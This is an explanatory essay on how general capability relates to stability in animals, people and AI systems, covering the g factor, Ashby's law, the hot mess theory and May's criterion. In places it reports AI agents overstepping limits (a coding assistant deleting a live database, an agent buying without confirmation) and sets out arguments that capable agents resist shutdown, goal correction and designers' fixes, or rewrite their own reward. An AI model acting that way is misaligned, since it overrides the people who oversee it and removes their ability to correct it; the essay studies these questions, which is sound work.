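# General Capability and Internal Stability in Animals, People and AI Systems

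## What capability and stability mean, and how they can be compared

General capability is how well a person, an animal or a machine performs across many different tasks. Stability is how well it keeps itself in working order while doing so: whether it acts consistently in the same situation, holds back impulses, notices and recovers from its mistakes, and keeps to its aims. Psychologists have long asked how the two are related in people, and biologists have asked the same about animal species. AI researchers have taken up the question because companies now give AI systems work without a person checking each step, and a capable system that behaves erratically can do more damage than a less capable one.

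Everyday examples are mixed. A pocket calculator almost never fails, while a laptop, which can do far more, freezes and crashes. But the laptop can also find a corrupted file and restore it from a backup, which no calculator can do. The evidence on people is also mixed. *High intelligence is not associated with a greater propensity for mental health disorders* (Williams, Peyre and colleagues, 2022) compared 16,137 people whose intelligence scores were more than two standard deviations above the population average with 236,273 people whose scores were closer to average. All were members of the UK Biobank, a large British health study. The high scorers had 31% lower odds of general anxiety and 33% lower odds of post-traumatic stress disorder, but 13% higher odds of an allergy and nearly double the odds of short sight.

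The popular picture of the clever but troubled person comes partly from how studies have chosen their participants. An earlier study found more disorders among very intelligent people, but it drew its 3,715 participants from American Mensa, a society for people who have scored in the top 2% on an intelligence test. Williams and colleagues point out that children often take such a test because a parent or teacher has noticed a problem with their behaviour.

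### General capability and the g factor

Early in the twentieth century, the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He proposed that this pattern comes from a single general factor, the g factor, which is a common source of differences in people's scores across a wide range of tests. To estimate it, researchers give many people many tests, calculate how strongly each pair of tests correlates, and use factor analysis to look for an unobserved quantity that would reproduce those correlations. Each test's loading measures how closely its scores follow the factor. The g factor typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the differences between people on any one test, and IQ scores are used as estimates of it.

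The factor is a statistical summary. Its value depends on the choice of tests, and psychologists know little about what produces the correlations. It describes differences between people, and need not correspond to any single thing inside a person. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) reviews simulations in which every individual varied over time along two, three or four separate dimensions, but a one-factor model still fitted a snapshot of the whole population.

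Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, applied the method to language models, the systems behind chatbots, and found that one general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance across 12 tests. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, also found a general factor in 156 models across 10 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). However, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models that produced several correlated factors, the largest of which correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. A common factor among AI models may therefore partly reflect that bigger models do better at nearly everything. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement.

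There is no equally standard set of tests for animal species, so researchers rely on a few problem-solving tasks or on brain size. Some theorists define intelligence as a cluster of abilities held together by stabilising mechanisms, which would make stability a small part of capability by definition. Keeping the two concepts separate allows the link between them to be tested.

### Five kinds of stability

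*Consistency* is behaving the same way when the same situation recurs. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, gave 72 examiners 25 pairs of prints that each had judged about seven months before, without telling them the pairs were repeats. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their decisions that the prints matched and 90.1% of their decisions that they did not. Handwriting examiners were less consistent, repeating 68% of their conclusions exactly, according to *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons*, though 92% came within one category of the original. Among animals, *Active crocodiles are less sociable* reports on 118 estuarine crocodiles over ten years. Differences between individuals were fairly consistent in how far they moved each day and much less consistent in how sociable they were.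 Haznitrama and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro three times on an identical search task, and its scores averaged 0.41 out of a maximum of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.38.

These figures sit on different scales, and it would be a mistake to line them up. The fingerprint figure is plain percentage agreement. Biologists instead use repeatability, which is

*R* = (variance between individuals) / (variance between individuals + variance within individuals).

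The crocodiles had an *R* of 0.37 for daily activity and 0.13 for sociability. *Repeatability and Predictability of Calf Feeding Behaviors* uses as its reference point a meta-analysis of 759 estimates, which also found an average of 0.37. But *R* depends on how much individuals differ from each other. If all the crocodiles behaved almost identically to one another, *R* could be low even though each animal was extremely consistent from day to day.

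*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures the consistency of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software tools. It runs each task five times, takes the success rate *p*, and computes (2*p* − 1)². Five successes out of five give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, so an agent can be consistent without being right. The fingerprint examiners were sometimes consistently wrong too, repeating 30% of the errors in which they had wrongly ruled out a match.

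*Self-control* is holding back an immediate response in favour of a better or later one. For example, a smoker trying to quit turns down a cigarette, and a trained dog waits beside a full bowl until its owner gives the signal. The best-known AI cases are failures. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's agent Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Both count as failures of self-control because the system took an action that an instruction or safeguard was meant to prevent, whether or not it felt an impulse.

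*Monitoring*, which psychologists call metacognition, is judging the quality of one's own thinking. The fingerprint examiners showed some of it, because they changed their minds more often on the comparisons they had rated difficult. To test an animal, an experimenter can let it skip a trial for a small but certain reward and see whether it skips mainly the trials it would have failed. With AI agents, researchers ask for a confidence rating after each task and check it against the outcome. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if its successes get higher ratings than its failures. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and reports 70% on every task has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its ratings are useless for deciding which answers to trust.

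*Repair* is a return to good functioning after an error, damage or disturbance. Some people relearn to speak after a stroke. A desert ant that misses its nest walks in widening loops until it finds the entrance. Rabanser and colleagues tested AI agents by making their tools fail at random, with a probability of 0.2, and dividing the agents' accuracy under these faults by their normal accuracy. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. Strictly, this ratio measures robustness, the ability to keep performing under disturbance. It cannot show whether an agent recovered from a fault or was never affected by it.

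*Goal constancy* is keeping the same aims over time and through changes to oneself. Examples include a student who spends ten years qualifying as a surgeon and a salmon that swims back to spawn in the river where it hatched. For AI, one example comes from the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the player has to discover by trial and error whether to match cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. When Haznitrama and colleagues presented the cards as images, weaker models made most of their errors after they had found the right rule. They drifted away from it or went back to a rule that the feedback had already shown to be wrong. This is a weak test of goal constancy, because each rule lasts only until the player has made five correct matches in a row. It also leaves out the harder part of the definition, which is keeping the same aims through changes to oneself.

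A system can have one of these properties and lack the others. A rock, for example, is perfectly consistent but can't repair itself if it cracks. In a well-known story, a digger wasp leaves her prey at the mouth of her burrow and goes inside to inspect the burrow. If an experimenter moves the prey a little way off, she drags it back and inspects the burrow again, supposedly as many times as the experimenter moves it. Such a wasp would be consistent but unable to get out of a loop. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the observation to the naturalist Henri Fabre in 1879 and calls the anecdote questionable, so it is safer to treat it as an illustration of the concept than as a fact about wasps.

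Other cases of uneven stability are better documented. *Personality over ontogeny in zebra finches* reports that single traits stayed repeatable over the long term, but the correlations between them did not hold. Most of the AI agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested coped well with failing tools, yet many did worse when only the wording of their instructions changed. Stability makes a mind dependable in whatever it does, including harm, so an agent could score well on all of these properties while pursuing an aim that its users would reject.

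### Four comparisons

People who claim that more capable minds are more stable, or less stable, often don't say what they are comparing. They may be comparing species, such as chimpanzees and lemurs, or individuals of one species, such as two people. AI researchers usually compare models of different sizes. Models from one family share a design and much of their training, much as members of a species share a body plan, while models from different companies differ in many ways besides size. Other claims are about changes in one individual over time, such as a child who grows up, an adult who learns a skill, or a model that engineers retrain. An AI that modifies itself also belongs in this last group, so the other comparisons provide only indirect evidence about it.

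An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. It has three groups of three members, and each pair of numbers gives a member's capability, then its stability.

| Group | Members | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 7), (2, 8), (3, 9) | (2, 8) |
| B | (4, 4), (5, 5), (6, 6) | (5, 5) |
| C | (7, 1), (8, 2), (9, 3) | (8, 2) |

Within every group, each additional point of capability goes with one more point of stability. Across all nine members, however, the correlation is −0.8, and the best-fitting line drops by 0.8 of a stability point for each point of capability. The trend reverses because average capability rises from 2 in group A to 8 in group C while average stability falls from 8 to 2, and these differences between groups outweigh the small increases within them.

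If the groups are species, a researcher who studied only species B would find that more capable individuals are more stable, while one who compared species averages would find that more capable species are less stable. Both would be correct, but it would be a mistake to assume that either result holds at the other level. For example, the species averages give no reason to expect the most capable member of B to be its least stable. Because each individual appears only once, the table also doesn't show whether the member of B at (5, 5) would become more or less stable if it gained a point of capability.

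Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008), in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*, describe the general case, in which an association reverses, shrinks or grows once an analysis takes a third variable into account. For example, people who work faster on mental tests also tend to be more accurate, but any one person who speeds up makes more mistakes. Kievit and colleagues also discuss a study of 307 children and adolescents that found no overall correlation between the thickness of the brain's cortex and *g*. When the data were split by age, the correlation was negative in early childhood and positive, at about 0.3, in late childhood. A correlation near zero therefore doesn't prove that two traits are independent, because two real relations can cancel out.

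It is hard to judge how often this happens. Kievit and colleagues cite a simulation with random data in which a full reversal appeared in only 1.67% of cases. But that rate may not apply to species, people and AI models, which differ in many ways that could affect both capability and stability. Findings about a group are certain to hold for its individual members only under a strict condition called ergodicity, which roughly means that everyone follows the same statistical process and that the process does not change over time. *Averting the Next Credibility Crisis in Psychological Science* warns that when this condition fails, group statistics may poorly describe some or even all of the people in a sample. In AI research, the third variable can be the task. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of model size on error-incoherence (the share of a model's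 error that comes from variation between repeated attempts) differs between easy and hard questions.

There are three competing views of how capability relates to stability. The first is that capability increases stability, because the abilities that solve problems in the world also help a mind find and correct its own faults. The second is that capability reduces stability, because a more capable mind has more parts and more possible courses of action, and so more ways to go wrong. The third is that the two are separate dimensions, so a gain in one does not by itself raise or lower the other.

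## The case that greater capability brings greater stability

Four arguments support the view that more capable minds are more stable. They concern the mental resources that self-control draws on, the number of responses a mind has to a disturbance, the reasons an agent has to protect its goals, and how people choose which AI systems to build and buy. None covers all five kinds of stability, and they have different weak points, so a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

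### Shared mental resources

A person who multiplies 17 by 24 in their head has to remember that 17 × 20 is 340 while working out that 17 × 4 is 68. Psychologists call the ability to hold and use information for a short time working memory. The person also has to stay focused on the calculation and ignore distractions, such as a conversation in the next room. The argument starts from the premise that hard problems in general require both working memory and control of attention.

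The argument's next premise is that self-control also depends on working memory and attention. A dieter walking past a bakery has to keep their goal in mind without any reminder from the street, and turn their attention away from the window. Monitoring makes similar demands, because people can only notice that they have gone wrong if they still remember what they meant to do. If problem solving and self-control use the same working memory and attention, then anything that improves these will make a person better at both.

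Something similar may hold for language models. A model uses the same mechanism to process the details of a task and the rules that limit what it may do, since both are parts of one text. A model that keeps better track of a long problem might therefore keep better track of a rule that came fifty pages earlier. The card-sorting results of Haznitrama and colleagues fit this, since weaker models often lost track of a rule they had already found. But card sorting is itself a test of cognitive ability, so these results are only weak evidence that ability improves anything else.

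The problem with the argument is that tasks that share a resource also compete for it. A dieter doing mental arithmetic has less working memory left for sticking to the diet. In the argument's defense, someone with more working memory has more to spare during any given problem. But capable people may also take on harder problems, which could leave them with no more to spare than anyone else.

Self-control can also fail for reasons unrelated to memory or attention. A smoker may light a cigarette while remembering that he is trying to quit. So if the argument is right, intelligence and self-control should be positively but far from perfectly correlated in people. Even that correlation would not prove that the two share a mechanism, because something else, such as a secure childhood, could improve both.

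### More responses to more disturbances

A thermostat that can only turn the heating on or off can handle a cold night but not a heatwave. The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby turned this kind of observation into a theorem, the law of requisite variety, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a book about the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

Ashby describes a game played on a table of outcomes. A disturbance determines the row. The regulator, which is whatever tries to keep things steady, sees the row and picks a column, and the outcome is the cell where the two meet. The regulator succeeds if it keeps the outcomes within a small acceptable set, as a healthy body keeps its temperature within a narrow range in any weather. The basic version of the law assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so the same response to different disturbances always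 gives different outcomes.

Suppose there are 12 disturbances and 3 responses. However the regulator matches responses to disturbances, it has to use at least one response for four or more of them, because using each response only three times would cover just 9. Those four disturbances then lead to four different outcomes. So the regulator cannot hold the outcomes to fewer than 4, and to hold them to a single one it would need 12 responses. In general,

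number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses.

Ashby also gives the law in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction: *V*<sub>O</sub> ≥ *V*<sub>D</sub> − *V*<sub>R</sub>, where *V*<sub>O</sub>, *V*<sub>D</sub> and *V*<sub>R</sub> are the variety of the outcomes, the disturbances and the responses. In the example, the disturbances have 3.58 bits of variety and the responses have 1.58, so the regulator can't reduce the variety of the outcomes below 2 bits, or four distinct outcomes.

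A regulator can do much worse than this minimum. In one of Ashby's tables, it has four responses to five disturbances but can never produce a certain outcome, because that outcome appears nowhere in the table. A regulator also has to tell the disturbances apart to choose the right response. Ashby used this to explain why animals with complex nervous systems have sensitive skins and a curiosity that exposes them to more than they immediately need to know. An animal can only counter a threat it has detected, so this exposure helps protect it even though it looks dangerous. He compared these animals to a fencer who wears no armour and survives by watching the opponent and parrying.

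On this argument, capable minds are more stable because they can distinguish more situations and respond to them in more ways. Ashby was thinking of disturbances from outside the organism, but his proof depends only on the table of disturbances and responses, so it applies equally to internal faults such as a false memory or a corrupted file. Having more responses helps only if some of them affect the fault. For example, a chess program may have thirty legal moves, but it can't use any of them to cool an overheating processor.

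A more serious difficulty is that new abilities bring new ways to go wrong. An AI assistant that gains access to its user's email can answer messages, but it can also send one to the wrong person, delete one by mistake, or follow a fraudster's instructions hidden inside one. The effect on stability depends on which grows faster, as these invented figures show:

| Change | Disturbances | Responses | Fewest possible outcomes |
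|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| Responses double, disturbances grow by half | 18 | 6 | 3 |
| Both double | 24 | 6 | 4 |
| Responses double, disturbances triple | 36 | 6 | 6 |

A regulator with twice as many responses can therefore perform better, equally well or worse. A defender can reply that some responses work against many different disturbances. Restoring a backup repairs a file no matter which fault damaged it, and stopping to ask for help works for almost any kind of confusion. Such responses break the assumption that no outcome appears twice in a column. Ashby's second version of the law allows for this by letting each outcome appear up to *k* times per column, which lowers the minimum by a factor of *k*. If *k* is 3, the minimum in the last row of the table drops from 6 to 2.

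But all-purpose responses do not always require much capability. *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements, which is normally enough for it to find food and avoid poisons in a complex environment. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, went further and called Ashby's principle a "limited tautology", useful in some control problems but not a general law. The mathematics is sound, but only observation can show whether its assumptions fit a particular mind. Where they do fit, a mind with few responses cannot be stable, but this does not imply that every new ability makes a mind more stable.

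### A reason to protect one's goals

An agent with a goal has a reason to stay in a fit state to pursue it. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro based an influential argument about advanced AI on this idea. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he claimed that almost all self-improving systems would protect their goals from modification unless their designers took steps to prevent it. He explained the reasoning in a conference talk and published the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

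Suppose a robot has the goal of playing chess and can change its own code. Making its algorithms more efficient would help it in every later game, but accidentally altering its goal could mean that it never plays chess again. Because the robot chooses its actions by its current goal, it has reason to prevent this by studying its own workings before it changes anything and by making its goal explicit so that later versions keep it. It also has reason to avoid being switched off, because it could then no longer play.

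The same reasoning applies beyond chess, so goal preservation is a standard example of a convergent instrumental goal, meaning one that helps achieve almost any other goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists it among the commonly suggested candidates.

Omohundro extends the argument from keeping goals constant to keeping preferences consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, using up time and energy without getting anywhere better. An agent that discovers such a loop in its own preferences has a reason to remove it.

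There are exceptions, because an agent can sometimes serve its present goal by changing it. Omohundro mentions an agent that deters attackers by giving itself a real desire for revenge. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes one that makes itself always honour contracts so that others will deal with it, and *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes one so poor that it accepts payment to promote a company's products. These cases are probably uncommon. A simpler and stronger objection to the argument is that an agent can have a reason to be stable without being able to be, like a smoker who has an excellent reason to quit but can't.

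Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out which abilities an agent would need. Their mathematical model contains agents that can rewrite themselves at any time. Each agent has a utility function, which is a rule that scores outcomes by how well they meet its goals, and each is perfectly rational by its own method of judging the future. The methods differ:

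- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future by whatever utility function it will have at that time. If a chess program of this kind finds a bug that lets it rewrite its utility function to give everything the top score, it will do so, and after that it has no reason to play well.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future by its present utility function but fails to foresee that changing itself will change its later actions. It is indifferent to such changes, so it may damage itself by accident.
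- A *realistic* agent uses its present utility function and does foresee how a change would affect its later actions. It leaves the bug alone, because a version of itself that was satisfied with any result would win fewer games.

Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent modifies itself, the modified agent will serve the original goals as well as the original agent would have. This partly supports Omohundro, since foreseeing the effects of a change takes capability. But they also point out that a more intelligent agent is more likely to discover how to modify itself. A hedonistic agent that became more intelligent would therefore be more likely to abandon its goals. On this model, capability protects an agent's goals only if the agent already judges changes by those goals.

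The proof also assumes that the agent never makes a suboptimal choice. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, dropped that assumption. They considered an agent whose choices can each fall short of the best by a small amount ε, and which values a reward one step away at a fraction γ of the same reward now. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so the most the agent can expect from any point onwards is 1/(1 − γ). In the worst case, the value lost by step *t* is

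min(ε / γ<sup>*t*−1</sup>, 1/(1 − γ)).

The loss grows because the agent discounts the future. A change that will do great harm at step 60 looks almost harmless at step 1, so an agent that tolerates small errors may accept it. If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, the most the agent can expect is 10. The possible loss is 0.01 at step 1, about 1.7 at step 50, and 10 by step 67. If the agent's choices are ten times more accurate, with an ε of 0.001, total loss becomes possible at step 89, only 22 steps later.

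Gaps in knowledge are less dangerous than imperfect choices. Tětek and colleagues found that if an agent chooses perfectly but is slightly wrong about the world or about what people want, the harm does not build up over time. Their results for imperfect choices describe the worst case in a model where the agent can modify itself without limit and no human corrects it. A defender of Omohundro could also reply that a capable agent would know it makes errors, and would check each change carefully or make very few. But how well an agent could check a more capable successor is itself a hard problem. Even if an agent kept its goals, that would not always be welcome. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent would resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified goal.

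### Selection by developers and customers

People's choices about which AI systems to develop and use could also favour stability. Some critics of the hot mess theory, which holds that more capable systems behave less coherently, have made this argument. Developers train AI systems to complete tasks, and a system that wanders off a task or undoes its own work fails. Training therefore tends to remove that behaviour, and customers abandon products that still show it. The systems that remain should be both capable and steady.

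Longer tasks make the pressure stronger. If an agent has a 1% chance of a fatal slip at each step, and slips are independent, it will finish a 100-step task about 37% of the time. With a 0.1% chance per step, it will finish about 90% of the time. A company that wants to sell AI systems for long projects therefore has to make slips rare or teach its systems to recover from them.

Omohundro describes a similar pressure between competing agents. Someone with inconsistent preferences may accept a series of bets that together guarantee a loss, so rivals have an incentive to find and exploit the inconsistency. Natural selection likewise acts against irrational behaviour that competing species can exploit. But he adds that markets and evolution act only on the weaknesses that competitors are exploiting at the time. An AI system may be stable wherever developers test it and customers watch it, but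 unstable everywhere else. The Replit assistant was already a commercial product when it deleted a live database. Omohundro answers that a self-improving AI would search for all of its own weaknesses, including those nobody has exploited yet. This requires the AI to have both a reason to be stable and the ability to act on it, so the doubts about Omohundro's first argument apply here too.

Selection can also raise average stability without making the more capable systems the more stable ones. If there are four systems, one for each combination of high or low capability and high or low stability, the two traits are uncorrelated. If customers then reject only the system that is low on both, the average stability of the remaining three is higher, but the correlation among them is −0.5, because two of the three are high on one trait and low on the other. A positive correlation would require a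 different kind of selection, such as customers tolerating faults in simple tools but demanding near-perfect reliability from systems that do complex work.

The selection argument also raises the question of whether stability is part of capability. One proposal defines general competence as intelligence multiplied by coherence, so an erratic genius would have little competence. This definition does not settle how intelligence and coherence are related, since a system could double its competence by doubling its intelligence with no change in coherence.

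Some measures of capability and stability are linked by definition. If capability means the average score on long tasks, an unstable system will score badly, so capable systems will be fairly stable. The consistency score that Rabanser and colleagues use depends only on the success rate, so an agent that improves from 80% to 100% on a task automatically becomes more consistent. Researchers can weaken the link by measuring stability separately and measuring capability on short problems or by the best of several attempts.

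Even the broadest definition of capability includes only the kinds of stability that its tasks require. A long programming project tests whether an agent stays on task and corrects its mistakes, but not whether it would keep the same goals after engineers retrained it or it rewrote its own code.

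## The case that greater capability costs stability

People can prove theorems and fly to the Moon, but they also break their diets, start arguments they regret and abandon plans they made a week earlier. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher then at Google, generalised from this kind of observation to argue that intelligence tends to make living creatures, organisations and machines behave less coherently. Two arguments he did not use, one from the mathematics of systems with many interacting parts and the other from evolution, also suggest that greater capability reduces stability.

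### The hot mess theory

Sohl-Dickstein was responding to a well-known worry about advanced AI. In the usual example, a company tells a superintelligent AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and the AI overthrows governments and covers the Earth in factories to do so. The example assumes that a very intelligent system would pursue one goal far more consistently than any person or institution. Sohl-Dickstein called this supercoherence and doubted that it comes with intelligence. By coherence he meant how well an agent's behaviour fits a single, self-consistent set of goals, so the term covers consistency, self-control and goal constancy.

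His theoretical argument is that complex systems are generally harder to control than simple ones, and that acting only in pursuit of one fixed goal is a very strong constraint. As a system becomes more intelligent it also becomes more complex, so the constraint should become harder to satisfy.

He gave no mathematics for this, but a simple count shows how it might work. Suppose an agent has a preference between every two of its options. Three options make three pairs, which allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns of preference. Six of the patterns fit a single ranking from best to worst. The other two are loops, like the endless trip between Memphis, New York and Chicago in Omohundro's example. With *n* options there are 2<sup>*n*(*n*−1)/2</sup> patterns, of which *n*! fit a ranking:

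| Options | Possible patterns | Patterns that fit a ranking | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
| 6 | 32,768 | 720 | 2.2% |
| 10 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | about 0.00001% |

An agent that chose between each pair of options by tossing a coin would almost never be coherent once it had ten options. But agents rarely choose like that. A shopper who always takes the cheapest item is consistent whether the shop sells three items or three thousand. The count therefore shows that a mind with more options has more need of a rule, or of training that has the same effect, but not that capable minds lack one.

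Sohl-Dickstein also pointed to the language models of early 2023. Their unexpected behaviour, he wrote, was badly thought out and changed with small details such as the wording of the request. It almost never served some other clear goal. He expected superintelligent systems to fail in the same way, mostly through unpredictable variation rather than steady pursuit of the wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues later tested this prediction on AI models. If Sohl-Dickstein is right, the failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than a planned takeover, and developers will anticipate them because the incoherence will be obvious at every stage.

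### The survey of 60 entities

To test the theory, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists he knew. All of them had a PhD or were working towards one, and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them wrote lists of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, with 60 entities in total. Five scientists then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence. One of the intelligence raters had also written the list of organisms.

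He tried to keep his own opinion from influencing the results. He did not tell the raters his hypothesis, and he gave each of them the list in a different random order. Nobody ranked both qualities, so no rater could adjust one ranking to fit the other. He asked the raters ranking intelligence to judge an entity's capability and ignore how effectively the entity uses it. He asked those ranking coherence the same question in several ways, including how far the entity was "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

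When he averaged the rankings, the entities that raters considered more intelligent were also judged less coherent. He reports this pattern within each category, though coherence differed between categories. At the same estimated intelligence, for example, raters judged AI models far less coherent than living creatures. But comparisons across categories are shaky. At least one rater ranked every organisation above every individual person in intelligence, reasoning that organisations are made of people. A reader who checked the data found that only two of the five intelligence raters had ranked GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, above an oak tree.

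The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein notes that the trend was still larger than the statistical uncertainty in the average rankings, so the disagreement is unlikely to have produced it by chance. But the raters may have been judging different things. If one took coherence to mean having a clear purpose and another took it to mean being predictable, their average would measure neither.

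He called the survey a pilot with suggestive results and raised several doubts about it. The most damaging is that clever behaviour may only look incoherent. A crow might pursue its goals as steadily as a sea anemone but seem less coherent because people understand fewer of the crow's reasons. He also thought the trend might reverse at some level of intelligence, if minds became able to examine their own behaviour and make it more coherent. An agent can also become more effective while losing coherence. If its raw capability rises from 100 to 1,000 while the share it applies coherently falls from 50% to 20%, its effective capability rises from 50 to 200.

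Critics added other explanations. One is that the list of organisations was biased, because someone listing well-known institutions will remember clever ones and well-run ones and tend to forget those that are neither. As with the customers who rejected only the AI system that was low on both traits, this creates a negative correlation even if there is none among institutions in general. The list of people ran only from average to high intelligence, because the scientist who wrote it was uncomfortable naming anyone unusually stupid. Sohl-Dickstein published no separate chart for people, and one critic who looked at the data on people thought it gave the theory little support.

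The lists of organisms and AI models are less open to that objection, but raters may have confused coherence with simplicity. An oak tree seems to have a clear purpose because it is easy to describe, but it is a poor example of the steady pursuit of a goal. Its behaviour serves its survival only in the conditions it is used to. In a drought, for example, it would not pull a lever that released water.

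People may judge the same failure differently depending on who commits it. A thermostat that runs the heating while a window is open seems limited, but a person who does this seems muddled, because the person could have closed the window. One critic suggested that as agents become more capable, their best performance improves faster than their typical performance, because choosing well is harder when there are more actions to choose from. If so, more capable agents do fall further below their own best, though they could still make fewer mistakes than simple agents.

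Several critics also rejected the conclusion about risk, arguing that a powerful agent can do great harm without being especially coherent. People were ranked as less coherent than simple organisms, but they kill vast numbers of amoebas whenever they clean a bathroom. This is a good reply to anyone who finds the hot mess theory reassuring, but it does not affect the claim that capability reduces stability.

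Judgements by 11 people are weak evidence for a law about all intelligent things. Sohl-Dickstein suggested replacing them with measurements, such as the share of an animal's food or time that goes to activities not directly linked to survival or reproduction. That measurement still requires judgement, because a researcher has to decide whether a kitten's play is wasted effort or practice for hunting.

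### A mathematical version: May's criterion

Ecologists have argued for decades over a similar question, whether an ecosystem with more species is more stable. Thorne (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, traces the debate to the ecologist Robert MacArthur, who observed in 1955 that food webs with more alternative routes for energy are more stable. A fox that eats rabbits, voles and birds can survive a bad year for rabbits. His point resembles Ashby's argument that a regulator needs many responses. But in 1970 Ashby and Mark Gardner ran computer simulations in which randomly connected systems became unstable once they had too many connections. Two years later the theorist Robert May worked out a general rule.

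May considered a system of *S* parts, such as the populations of *S* species, at a point where nothing is changing. Each part would return to normal by itself after a small disturbance, at a rate set to 1. He then let the parts affect one another at random. Any part affects any other with probability *C*, called the connectance. The effects are as likely to be positive as negative, and their typical size is σ. If the small deviations from normal form a list *x*, they change according to

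d*x*/d*t* = (*B* − *I*)*x*,

where *B* is a table of the random effects and *I* stands for each part's own tendency to recover.

Any disturbance is a mixture of basic patterns, and the mathematics assigns each pattern a number, called an eigenvalue, whose real part is the rate at which the pattern grows or shrinks. The system is stable if all of these rates are negative. When *S* is large, the eigenvalues of *B* lie roughly within a disc around zero with a radius of σ√(*SC*), and subtracting *I* moves the disc one unit to the left. All the rates are then negative only if the radius is less than 1, so the system is almost certainly stable if

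σ√(*SC*) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if σ√(*SC*) is greater than 1.

Suppose the connectance *C* is 0.2 and σ is 0.4. With 25 parts, σ√(*SC*) is 0.89 and the system is stable. With 100 parts it is 1.79, so a small disturbance grows. The limit is 31 parts. Adding parts destabilizes the system because each part receives pushes from about *SC* others. Although random pushes partly cancel, their combined size grows with the square root of their number, while the part's own tendency to recover stays the same. To keep 100 parts stable, a designer would have to cut *C* to below 0.0625 or σ to below about 0.22.

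Sohl-Dickstein does not mention May, and applying the rule to minds is only an analogy. The parts might be a person's desires and habits, or an AI agent's tools and memories. If the analogy holds, a mind that kept adding parts and connecting them at random would eventually stop recovering from small disturbances. But stability in May's sense is closest to repair and has little to do with whether an agent keeps the same goals. *S* is also a count of parts, not a measure of capability, and a mind could become more capable by improving the parts it has.

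The larger problem with the analogy is the assumption of randomness. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) describes May's article as "something of a polemic" against the belief that complexity automatically brings stability. His random system serves as a baseline for what to expect without any helpful structure, and he urged ecologists to look for the "devious strategies" by which real ecosystems stay stable. *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023) likewise sees the lasting value of his result in the attention it draws to such structures. Researchers have identified several:

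- *Stronger recovery.* If each part recovers at a rate *d* instead of 1, the criterion becomes σ√(*SC*) < *d*, as Jacquet (2016) writes it. Doubling *d* allows four times as many parts.
- *Separate blocks.* May used Gardner and Ashby's results to compare two ways of arranging the same average number of links among 12 species. Scattered at random, they left almost no chance of stability. When he confined them to three separate groups of four, the chance rose to 35%.
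- *Weaker links.* *Modeling biological networks* (2021) reports that in communities of microbes, greater diversity goes with weaker interactions between species, which helps to keep σ√(*SC*) down.
- *Opposing effects.* More rabbits lead to more foxes, which then reduce the number of rabbits. According to *Stability Criteria for Complex Ecosystems* (2011), a system made only of such predator–prey pairs is stable up to a limit of about 2.75 instead of 1. If σ is 0.5 and *C* is 0.1, a random system reaches its limit at 40 species and a predator–prey system at about 304.

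Thorne shows why opposing effects help keep a system stable. If each prey species benefits its predator exactly as much as the predator harms it, the two effects cancel in the relevant equation, and the system is stable at any size. He argues more generally that the useful question is which structures let a system stay stable as it grows.

Structure does not always remove the limit. *Higher-order interactions in random Lotka-Volterra communities* (2024) notes that extending May's analysis to other kinds of random system changed the numbers but still left a limit on complexity. In some other models, adding complexity makes stability more likely. May's rule is therefore best read as a warning about adding parts without organising them.

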